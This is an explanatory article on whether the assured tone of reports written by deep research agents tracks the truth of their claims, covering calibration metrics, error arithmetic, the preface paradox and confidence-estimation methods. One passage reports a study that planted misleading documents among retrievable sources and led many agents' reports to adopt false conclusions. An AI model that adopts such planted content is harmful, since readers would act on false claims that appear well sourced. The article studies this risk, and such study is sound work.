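# Whether a synthesised report's confidence signals the correctness of its content

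## What a synthesised report is and what its confidence means

A synthesised report is a long text that one or more language models assemble from material gathered in earlier steps. The best-known systems for producing such reports are deep research agents, which take one request, plan and run searches, read the results and write a cited report. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. According to *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the usual job involves reading hundreds of web pages and writing more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

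Few readers will check a text of that size line by line, so most rely on its tone, which is usually even and assured. Whether that tone indicates how much of the content is correct depends on which parts of the system had access to the evidence, what "confidence" means, and what counts as correct.

### How the report comes about

A pipeline is a chain of steps, each of which works on the output of the earlier ones. The simplest pipeline worth studying has four roles, each filled by a language model with its own instructions.

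| Step | Receives | Hands on | Reads the sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request | A list of sub-questions | No |
| Researchers | One sub-question each | Notes with citations | Yes |
| Writer | The request, the plan and the notes | The report | No |
| Reviewer | The report | Corrections or approval | No |

Only the researchers read the sources. Everyone after them works from text written in earlier steps. A handoff is any point where one step's output becomes the next step's input.

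Real systems depart from this model in both directions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes leading open-source systems in which a "searcher" compresses the retrieved pages, a "researcher" writes cited notes from the searcher's output, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report, so even the researcher may work from a summary. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes the company's own system, which is close to the table. Sub-agents collect raw pages, an extra model call cleans up their findings, and the final writer gets only the research brief and those findings. Raw pages are left out because they are long and would overwhelm the model that has to coordinate the work.

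Zhu and colleagues go further and remove the web tools from their report writer so that it treats the notes as its only source of facts, although the archived pages are in the same workspace and every note points to one of them. By contrast, in *DRBench* (2025), a test of deep research inside companies, the baseline agent's report writer can query the retrieved content as well as the findings. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a separate citation agent that receives both the documents and the report, but only after the report has been written, and its task is to find where citations belong.

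The reviewer's position is the one most likely to mislead an outsider, since "reviewed" sounds like "checked". In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-agent chain for financial analysis in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without source documents, confidence scores or any record of where a figure came from. Their reviewer can test whether the report is internally consistent, but a wrong figure will pass if it is the same throughout. They call this the dominant design for complex tasks, which may be too strong given the variety above, but nothing in the design is unusual.

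Some systems can repeat an earlier step when a later one shows that more is needed. *SurveyWeave* (2026) describes older systems for writing literature surveys in which retrieval, outlining and writing each run once, and early mistakes carry through to the end.

The step that determines how confident a report sounds usually has not read the evidence. A researcher model may have read a shaky blog post and a careful official statistic, but the writer sees only a note on each, so the difference in their quality is lost unless the notes record it. In an earlier version of LangChain's system, sub-agents wrote sections in parallel. The reports came out disjointed, so the company moved all the writing into one call. That surely made the reports read better, but it probably also means that well-evidenced and thinly evidenced findings are now written in the same tone.

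### What "confidence" refers to

Arguments about whether a report's confidence means anything tend to slide between several senses of the word.

Apparent assurance is the impression of certainty that a report gives through its tone, structure and citations. No step in the pipeline computes it. Expressed confidence is the certainty that the text states for a given claim, as a number or in words, including hedges such as "may" or "suggests" that lower it. Estimated confidence is an estimate of the probability that a model is right. It can come from the model's token probabilities, from how often the same claim recurs when the model answers repeatedly, from a separate trained predictor, or from asking the model directly.

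Suppose a report on a battery factory contains the sentence "The plant will probably open in 2027." The word "probably" is expressed confidence. If an engineer runs the research step ten times and six runs give 2027, then 0.6 is an estimated confidence, which the reader sees only if the system prints it. A tidy timetable beside the sentence and a citation after it add the same apparent assurance whether the ten runs agree or give ten different years.

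The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats token probabilities, disagreement between samples and textual hedges as "uncertainty signals", and asks whose uncertainty each signal expresses and who acts on it. The first question is hard to answer for a synthesised report, because different sources of uncertainty can produce the same sentence. The word "probably" may be the source's own caution, copied into the notes, or the researcher model's doubt about the source, or a stylistic habit of the writer model that reflects no doubt at all.

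Confidence can apply to a whole report or to a single claim, meaning one statement that a reader can check on its own. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the practical case for assessing confidence claim by claim. If three of a response's four claims are right, a reader who knows only that the whole response scores 0.7 cannot tell which claims to trust.

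### Supported is not the same as true

A claim is supported if its source backs it, and true if it matches the facts. A supported claim can be false because its source is wrong, and a true claim can cite an unrelated page.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated credible-looking documents supporting conclusions they had confirmed to be false, and placed them among the material that deep research agents could retrieve. No report adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but 54.7% did when a single one was included, on average across seven combinations of system and model. Anyone checking the false claim in one of these reports against the planted document would have found that the document supported it. Yet the three models used in the open-source agents had each classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked directly. Because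 the documents were built to mislead, the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary web research goes wrong, but it does show that a large share of reports can contain false claims that their sources support.

Much of the literature uses "factuality" to mean only that the cited source supports the claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a benchmark, gives a claim a factuality score of 1 if its cited source fully backs it, 0 if the backing is partial and −1 if there is none. Anthropic used a model as a judge, and its "factual accuracy" criterion was whether claims match sources. This usage is understandable because support is much easier to check than truth, but readers will naturally take a high factuality score to mean that the claims are true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, uses a checking prompt that requires separate verdicts on the citation and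 the fact, and forbids using extra evidence to pass a citation that fails on its own.

Hirsch and colleagues use an even weaker standard. They test each agent against its own inputs, which they assume are sound, to find the agent that introduced a given mistake. A writer that copies a researcher's error word for word passes this test. So a sentence can be faithful to the notes even if the source doesn't support it, and a sentence that the source does support can still be false.

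The meaning of a confidence score also depends on the choice of standard. Abbasli and colleagues tune their scores to the probability that evidence supports a claim. If the scores are well tuned, about 15% of claims scored 0.85 lack support, but the score doesn't directly measure how many are false.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the proportion of claims that are true. If confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. The standard measures all use a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of $N$ claims and an outcome $z_i$ that equals 1 if claim $i$ is true and 0 if it is false.

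A report with ten claims is enough to illustrate every formula. The writer gives 90% confidence to six claims, five of which are true, and 60% confidence to the other four, two of which are true.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of true claims and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

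In the upper bin, 5/6 (0.833) of the claims are true and the confidence is 0.9, so the gap is 0.067. In the lower bin, 0.5 of the claims are true and the confidence is 0.6, so the gap is 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the claims gives 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08, where 0 would be perfect.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

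$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A true claim at 90% has a penalty of 0.01 and a false one 0.81. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The penalties for the ten claims add up to 5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.90, so the score is 1.90 / 10 = 0.19.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a true claim picked at random has higher confidence than a false one picked at random. With $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false claims,

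$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_T\, n_F}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the formula without the half point for ties, which is harmless when ties are rare but matters a great deal below. The small report has seven true and three false claims, which make 21 true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 10 pairs, the false claim in 2, and the two tie in 9. Counting each tie as half a point gives (10 + 4.5)/21, or about 0.69.

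A different writer might give every claim 90% confidence in a report of 100 claims, of which 90 are true. All the claims fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so the calibration error is 0. For AUROC, there are 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of one true and one false claim, and every pair is tied. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 450/900 = 0.5. The writer's confidence matches the report's overall accuracy but doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. A reader who has time to check ten claims, and only the stated confidence to guide the choice, can expect to find one of the ten errors, the same as by choosing at random.

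Confidence can score well on ECE without helping to separate correct claims from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both give this as the reason to report AUROC next to ECE. Uninformative confidence can even get the better ECE. Assigning 70% to all ten claims in the small report improves ECE from 0.08 to 0 but lowers AUROC from 0.69 to 0.5, which is chance level.

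The Brier score gets that comparison right, giving the flat 70% a score of 0.21, which is worse than 0.19. It can do so because it combines calibration with a reward for sorting claims into groups with different error rates, which statisticians call resolution. But it can mislead when the reports being compared have different error rates. A constant confidence equal to the share $p$ of true claims always scores $p(1-p)$, so the flat 90% writer gets 0.09, apparently far better than the first writer's 0.19, only because fewer of its claims are false. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor that always gave one value scored 0.25, which equals $p(1-p)$ when half the answers are right.

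AUROC can also make a poor confidence signal look good. A signal that gives every true claim 52% and every false one 51% scores a perfect 1, although those percentages are badly wrong as probabilities. Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination, because the usual corrections rescale the scores without changing their ranking, as Abbasli and colleagues point out. The two also vary independently in real signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several and found calibration errors too close to tell apart, while agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. However, the pooled figures came from a different set of questions for each signal.

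### Three questions about a report's assurance

"Does the report's confidence mean anything?" is therefore too vague to answer, because it combines at least three questions that can have different answers, as the example of the flat 90% writer shows.

One question is whether more assured reports contain a smaller share of false claims. The flat 90% writer states that share correctly for its own report. But assurance can track the share across reports only if assurance varies. If every report sounds equally certain, a report with 2% false claims and one with 20% tie in assurance, for the same reason that the 900 pairs of claims tied above.

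Another question is whether a report's confidence tracks the presence of *any* error. This is what matters to someone who intends to act on the whole report, since a single false premise may invalidate its recommendation. A report with 8% false claims has four times the share of one with 2%, but they count the same on this measure because both contain at least one false claim.

The last is *location*, which is whether confidence within a report drops where the errors are. The writer who puts 90% on every claim fails this test completely. Good average calibration over the whole text can also hide a bad section. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model whose calibration error in Portuguese was 0.045 overall and 0.312 on date-and-time items, although part of that gap is an artefact of small groups. Even confidence scores with a respectable AUROC may locate errors only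 roughly. In the simulation from *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a predictor that used each question's difficulty and ignored the answer reached 0.83. A report that hedged more on difficult topics could do well in the same way, directing readers to the right section without showing them which sentences in it were wrong.

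## How many errors a confident report should be expected to contain

Even a report whose confidence matches its accuracy can be expected to contain errors. A long report can easily make a hundred claims, and if each is 98% likely to be true, it will contain about two false claims on average. The expected number of errors depends only on these probabilities, but the chance that the report contains none also depends on whether errors tend to occur together.

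### The arithmetic of a hundred claims

Let $p_i$ be the probability that claim $i$ is true in a report of $N$ claims. The expected number of false claims is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

A claim with $p = 0.98$ adds 0.02 errors on average, and these contributions add up whether or not the errors have anything to do with each other. The chance of an error-free report is less straightforward. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, it is the product of the probabilities:

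$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

A report of five sections with twenty claims each contains 100 claims. If each claim is 98% likely to be true, the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the chance of none, assuming errors are independent, is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. At 95% per claim, the expected number is five and the chance of none is about 0.6%. Few readers would notice a difference of three percentage points in the reliability of a single claim, but over 100 claims it makes an error-free report very rare instead of unusual.

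| Chance that each claim is true | Expected errors in 100 claims | Chance of no error in the report | Chance of no error in a section of 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

A report has an even chance of being error-free only if each claim is about 99.3% likely to be correct. At 98% per claim, the last column shows that two sections in three are error-free. On average, then, fewer than two of the five sections contain an error, but a reader can't tell from these figures which ones.

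Claims in real reports are often not independent, because several rest on the same source. Suppose all twenty claims in one section come from a single source, and are either all true (98% of the time) or all false (2% of the time). Each claim is still 98% likely to be true, so the expected number of errors is still two. But the chance of an error-free report rises to $0.98^{80} \times 0.98 = 0.98^{81}$, or about 19%, while in 2% of reports the whole section is false.

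If each of the five sections rests on its own single source, so that its twenty claims are all true or all false, the chance of an error-free report is $0.98^5$, or about 90%, and every report in the remaining 10% contains at least twenty false claims. The average is still two. "Two errors expected" can therefore describe a report that usually has a couple of scattered errors, or one that usually has none but occasionally has twenty or more. Each claim has 98% confidence in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart from those figures alone. A hundred claims at 98% are compatible with any chance of an error-free report from 0 to 98%, depending on how the errors are related.

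A spot check can also reveal more when errors are dependent. If all twenty claims in a section rest on one source, finding one of them false is reason to doubt the rest, which it would not be if the errors were independent. But the reader has to check the claim against a different source, because the shared one supports all twenty.

### The preface paradox

It may seem odd to assert a hundred things with confidence while expecting two of them to be false. Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) described an honest author's predicament. In prefaces, authors customarily thank colleagues and take responsibility for any remaining errors. Some also admit that there *are* errors, and Makinson thought they often sincerely believed this rather than saying it out of politeness.

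Suppose that a book contains the statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and that the author believes each one. The author has written other books and received corrections from readers, so it is reasonable to believe that this book also contains at least one false statement. In symbols, that belief is

$$\neg(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n)$$

An author's admission that a book contains at least one error can't be true together with all $n$ statements in the book. The author therefore knowingly holds logically incompatible beliefs, yet seems to be behaving sensibly. Claiming instead that the book was entirely free of error would seem rash.

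Makinson's own tentative reply was that each belief is rational, including the one in the preface, but the set of beliefs isn't. He conceded the unwelcome implication that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set. Much later, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that inconsistent belief can be rational and concluded that combining separate conclusions into one is unreliable when each is uncertain.

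Someone can consistently be 98% confident in each of a hundred independent claims and 87% confident that at least one is false, because the second figure follows from the first. The problem arises when degrees of confidence are converted into yes-or-no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a well-known way to do this, the Lockean thesis, which holds that a rational person believes a claim exactly when their confidence in it reaches some threshold between 1/2 and 1. With a threshold of 85%, this person believes each of the hundred claims and also believes that at least one is false. These beliefs lead to a contradiction if we add conjunction closure, the principle that if it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe that all of them are true.

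A common reply is to reject conjunction closure. In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva (2024) explains why with an example of twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. Their joint probability is about 0.28, so closure would make it rational to believe a conjunction that is much more likely false than true. The drawback of rejecting closure is that rationally believing each premise of an argument no longer guarantees that it is rational to believe the conclusion.

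Other philosophers keep closure and change what counts as belief. If belief requires certainty, combining beliefs adds no risk of error, but the author no longer believes any of the hundred claims, because none is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports further objections from Roorda, who argues that people fully believe many things they would not bet a million dollars on to win one dollar, and that the standard rule for updating on evidence never lets someone give up a belief they treat as certain.

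Hannes Leitgeb's version, which both reference works describe, lets the threshold vary with context and sets it at the probability of the strongest proposition that the person believes. It preserves both closure and consistency, but limits how much anyone can believe at once, because that strongest proposition must be more likely true than false. At 98% per claim, a conjunction of 34 independent claims just passes, at 50.3%, and a conjunction of 35 fails. On this view, the author can't believe the whole hundred-claim report.

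One can also deny that rational belief requires high confidence, or give up yes-or-no belief altogether. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suspected that degrees of belief already captured everything useful in the ordinary notion of belief. Using only degrees of belief would remove the paradox, but there is no obvious way to do this in a report written in plain declarative sentences without printing a probability beside each claim.

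None of these replies changes the 13%. They disagree about what an author can be said to believe, but a reader doesn't need to settle that before deciding whether to act on a report. A report that is confident throughout isn't necessarily overconfident, because each sentence may deserve the confidence it expresses. But the reader should be less confident that all the sentences are true. If a recommendation depends on ten independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false.

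Silva's discussion of closure suggests relying on claims one at a time where possible, and recalculating the probability whenever a conclusion needs several. A confident report makes this harder because its conclusion usually has the same tone as its premises. In "The plant will open in 2027, so the supplier should expand", the advice can sound as certain as the forecast, even if it also depends on assumptions about demand, financing and competitors.

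A general disclaimer such as "This report may contain errors" helps little, because it is true of nearly any report. Makinson distinguished his problem from an older one about sentences such as "I believe that there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong". The author in his problem makes the stronger statement that errors actually exist. "Expect about two false claims among the hundred below" goes further and gives a rate that someone could test, though it still doesn't tell the reader which claims are false.

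The stronger statement also needs evidence. Makinson's author has learned from corrections to earlier books. A writer model given only a request and a set of notes has no such record, so its estimate of its error rate is partly guesswork unless someone checks its earlier reports and supplies the results.

### Whether longer reports are less accurate

The calculations so far assume that a claim in a long report is as reliable as one in a short report. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. The model had no access to search.

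The automatic checker split each text into single facts and compared each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a fact, the checker looked for support in Google results. Factual precision, the share of facts it found support for, fell from 94.5% in biographies of 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

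These declines are small in percentage terms, but longer text also has more facts to get wrong. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, because it has five times as many facts and an error rate of 9.5% rather than 5.5% (5 × 9.5/5.5 is about 8.6). A hundred claims would contain nine or ten errors on average at 90.5% accuracy, and about three at 96.9%.

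The decline in measured accuracy as biographies get longer is more reliable than the accuracy figures themselves. The checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of 786 facts, so its own mistakes may be more common than the errors it was counting. Part of the decline may also come from the checker, if longer biographies include more obscure facts that are true but hard to find online.

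Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes on the biographies. One was error propagation, in which an early mistake leads the model into later ones. They marked each fact as supported or unsupported and measured how strongly errors correlated with later errors. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next fact and close to zero beyond that.

They also falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the second sentence it dropped only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and in everything after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence against the idea that one mistake generally leads to more. It is weaker evidence about reports, because little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, whereas a wrong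 market size can affect every later calculation.

The correlation of 0.1 allows a check on the independence assumption. In the hundred-claim report where each claim has a 98% chance of being true, a claim that follows a true one would have a 98.2% chance. If only the immediately preceding claim matters, the chance of an error-free report becomes $0.98 \times 0.982^{99}$, or about 16% instead of 13%. So correlation between neighbouring facts makes only a small difference here, far smaller than a shared source for every section would make.

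However, the measure leaves out differences between texts because it compares each fact with the average for its own biography. If half of all reports had claims that were each 99% likely to be correct, and the other half had claims at 97%, the average would still be two errors per report, but about 21% of reports would have no errors. Most of these error-free reports would be on well-documented subjects.

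Another possible cause is long context. A model may become less accurate simply because it has more preceding text to take into account. To test this, the researchers kept a section on a person's career at 200 words and varied the length of the section before it. When the earlier section covered early life and grew from 100 to around 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the earlier section covered personal life, precision rose slightly as that section grew. At these lengths, preceding text made almost no difference.

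The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well, which the researchers call facts exhaustion. A short biography can stick to the facts the model has learned best, but a longer one needs details it has learned less and less well. The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two topics, and pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Splitting the text between two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

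This fits the exhaustion explanation well, because total length was the same and only the amount required on each topic changed. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody inspected the model's knowledge, and it comes from a single model.

Deep research agents draw on retrieved sources as well as memory. For them, the nearest equivalent to running out of remembered facts is probably a writer model filling a fixed-length section from thin notes. If so, errors should depend less on the report's total length than on how long each section must be relative to the available evidence. A long report with plenty of notes for every section could then be more accurate than a short one written from only a few. This is a conjecture from the biography experiments, which did not include retrieval.

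### Whether errors gather at the end

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested four small models from 2024 on summarising long documents, a task closer to report writing. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The documents ran from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers asked for summaries of 200 to 2,000 words, depending on the document. They then divided each summary into five equal parts, split it into single facts and used another model to score how well the source document supported each fact, rather than whether the fact was true.

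For three of the four models, the last fifth of long summaries of Wikipedia articles scored lower than the average of the first four fifths at every document length, by 1.5 to 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. Mistral showed no consistent decline, with its last fifth scoring anywhere from 5.5 points lower to 2.3 points higher. The final part of Llama's summaries of scientific papers and government reports also scored lower at every length.

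Yang and colleagues tested whether the endings of summaries are harder to support simply because the main points come first. They compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. Scores for the human summaries dipped around the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 60 points at the end. The researchers suggest that a model writing a long summary increasingly draws on its own earlier sentences rather than on the source. They found this shift in Llama but not in Mistral, which matches the difference in scores, although two models are too few to establish a cause.

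Some of the decline may also come from the scoring. The method compares each fact with one passage of the source at a time and keeps the best match. A closing sentence that correctly combines several passages could score low because no single passage supports it. Models often write such sentences, and the news highlights used as human summaries generally don't have them. This wouldn't explain why Mistral lacks the pattern, unless Mistral ends its summaries differently.

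These results don't directly contradict the finding that preceding text made no difference to biographies. GPT-4o wrote those biographies without a source document, so its own text couldn't displace one, as it can when a model summarises a document or writes a report from notes.

How a system divides the work seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues had the model summarise sections of a document separately and then merge the summaries, the gap between the last fifth and the rest fell from 10.3 points to 2.0. Another method, meant to keep the model closer to its source while writing, improved the first four fifths but left the last unchanged, so the gap grew to 15.8 points. A method can therefore raise the average without improving the weakest part of a text. The merging result is also evidence against having one model call write a whole report, as LangChain now does for coherence, although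 neither study tested reports of that length.

Both studies used models from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to the error rates of current systems. The need to let $p$ vary within a report still applies. Suppose that claims in the first four sections of the hundred-claim report are 98.5% likely to be true and those in the last section 96%. The expected number of errors is 80 × 0.015 + 20 × 0.04 = 2, the same as before, and if errors are independent, the chance of none is still about 13%. But the last section now contains 40% of the expected errors in 20% of the claims. A reader with time to check only one section should choose that one, but couldn't tell this from a report that expresses 98% confidence throughout.

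## How well models' confidence estimates match the truth of their claims

If a system could accurately estimate how likely each claim in its report is to be true, it could direct readers to the weak sections. These estimates can come from token probabilities, the model's own stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers or a trained predictor. The methods measure different things, so they can give very different numbers for the same claim.

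### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a claim gives the chance that the model would produce exactly those words. This product shrinks as a claim gets longer, whether or not the claim is true. For open models, Abbasli and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean, which adjusts for the number of tokens $T$:

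$$\mathrm{conf}(c) = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a claim about a factory has four tokens and ends with the year it will open. If the model gives 0.9 to each of the first three tokens and 0.4 to the year, the claim's confidence, calculated as a geometric mean, is $(0.9^3 \times 0.4)^{1/4}$, or about 0.73. The year is the part most likely to be wrong, but averaging it with three predictable tokens raises the score well above 0.4. Confidence can also be too low. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one fact but splits it among five equally good phrasings, each phrasing gets a low probability.

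*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tested how well token probabilities distinguish true claims from false ones in long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The AUROC was 0.69 for claims in biographies but only 0.54, barely better than chance, on FactBench, a broader benchmark of requests for factual answers. Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities.

The probabilities that models assign to their outputs once looked like a more promising measure of confidence. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that recent image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. They corrected most of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant, chosen using labelled examples, before converting them into probabilities. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported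 that large language models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could often judge whether their own answers were true.

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) shows that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after the initial training on text. They matched much less closely after the later training that made it a useful assistant. This finding covers token probabilities for one model on one exam, so it doesn't tell us how accurate today's models are when someone asks them to state their confidence as a number.

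### Asking for a number

The method that takes the least compute is to have the model write a probability next to its answer. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its finished answer and ask how likely it is to be true. The 2022 version used the probability of the token "True", but with closed models researchers usually have to use a written number instead.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared both versions with agreement among repeated answers. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and dropped one because its answer was disputed.

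| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), given afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Asking the models for their confidence worked very well here. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little. DeepSeek's P(True) had a larger calibration error because it was too low, averaging 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right.

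A model's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and either paraphrased the request or asked for the probability of being wrong. Confidence scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a system flagged every claim below 0.8 for checking, rewording its request for confidence would change which claims it flagged.

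A model generates its confidence estimate in the same way as any other text, so the estimate may partly reflect a learned tendency to sound sure. This would explain why some models give nearly the same estimate for every claim.

### Agreement over repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times and counting how often a claim recurs shows how stable the answer is. Unstable answers are often guesses, but a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it every time.

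In the trivia test, all three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie. More samples would reduce the ties but would do little to detect an error that the model makes consistently.

Other studies, including *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics* and *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), have found agreement more informative than stated confidence. *LoVeC* tested biographies written by Llama 3 8B, using Spearman correlation to measure how closely the ranking of sentences by confidence matched their ranking by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. LUQ, an agreement method for long text, reached 0.64, while asking the model directly for its confidence reached 0.11.

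The most likely explanation for these differing results is that small, older models are poor at stating their confidence as a number, while newer, larger ones are much better at it. But the tasks also differ, and none of these studies ran both models on both tasks. Generating repeated answers also takes a lot of compute, particularly when each one is a full report.

### Training a predictor

A trained predictor learns from claims that a person or program has already labelled true or false. The simplest kind only rescales an existing score. Platt scaling, for example, fits two constants $a$ and $b$ to turn a score $s$ into a probability:

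$$\mathrm{conf} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

In tests by Abbasli and colleagues on trivia questions, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.046 to 0.013 but raised that of GPT-4o from 0.090 to 0.232. A correction that fits its training examples can be wrong for new ones, even from the same benchmark.

Larger predictors can also change the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of P(True) with additional training, and its Spearman correlation on biographies rose from 0.17 to 0.40, still well below the 0.64 from agreement. Liu and Wang tested LitCab, which learns a small adjustment to the model's internal state. On FactBench, it raised AUROC from 0.541 to 0.575 but increased calibration error from 0.162 to 0.212.

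These methods need labelled claims, and the larger ones usually need access to the model's weights. They also learn any errors in the labels. If a checker wrongly marks obscure facts as false, the predictor will learn to assign low confidence to obscure facts.

### How current models perform

Writing a report requires handling evidence as well as recalling facts, so the most relevant recent test is in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). The test gave models a folder of synthetic financial documents and 41 questions, most of which required linking facts from several places. Each model searched the folder with its own tools, answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

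Most of the answers fell in the top confidence band, between 90 and 100. The table shows how often those answers were right for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Folder | Answers at 90–100 | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Needed documents only | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Needed documents only | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
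| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points with both the small folder and the full one. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated with the small folder and slightly overconfident with the full one.

The models differed just as much in how well their confidence separated wrong answers from right ones. With the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence below 90 for only five answers. Four of these were wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning, but its other 22 errors came with no such warning. Fable 5 went below 90 on 37 of the 118 answers for which it gave a number, including 14 of its 23 errors. If answers in the same confidence band are treated as tied, these counts give an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

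These figures probably overstate the models' overconfidence. Sánchez later audited the automatic grader and found that it rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Across all six models in the study, 72% of the answers marked wrong when the models had the full folder had a confidence of at least 80. Under provisional corrected scoring, the share fell to about 50%.

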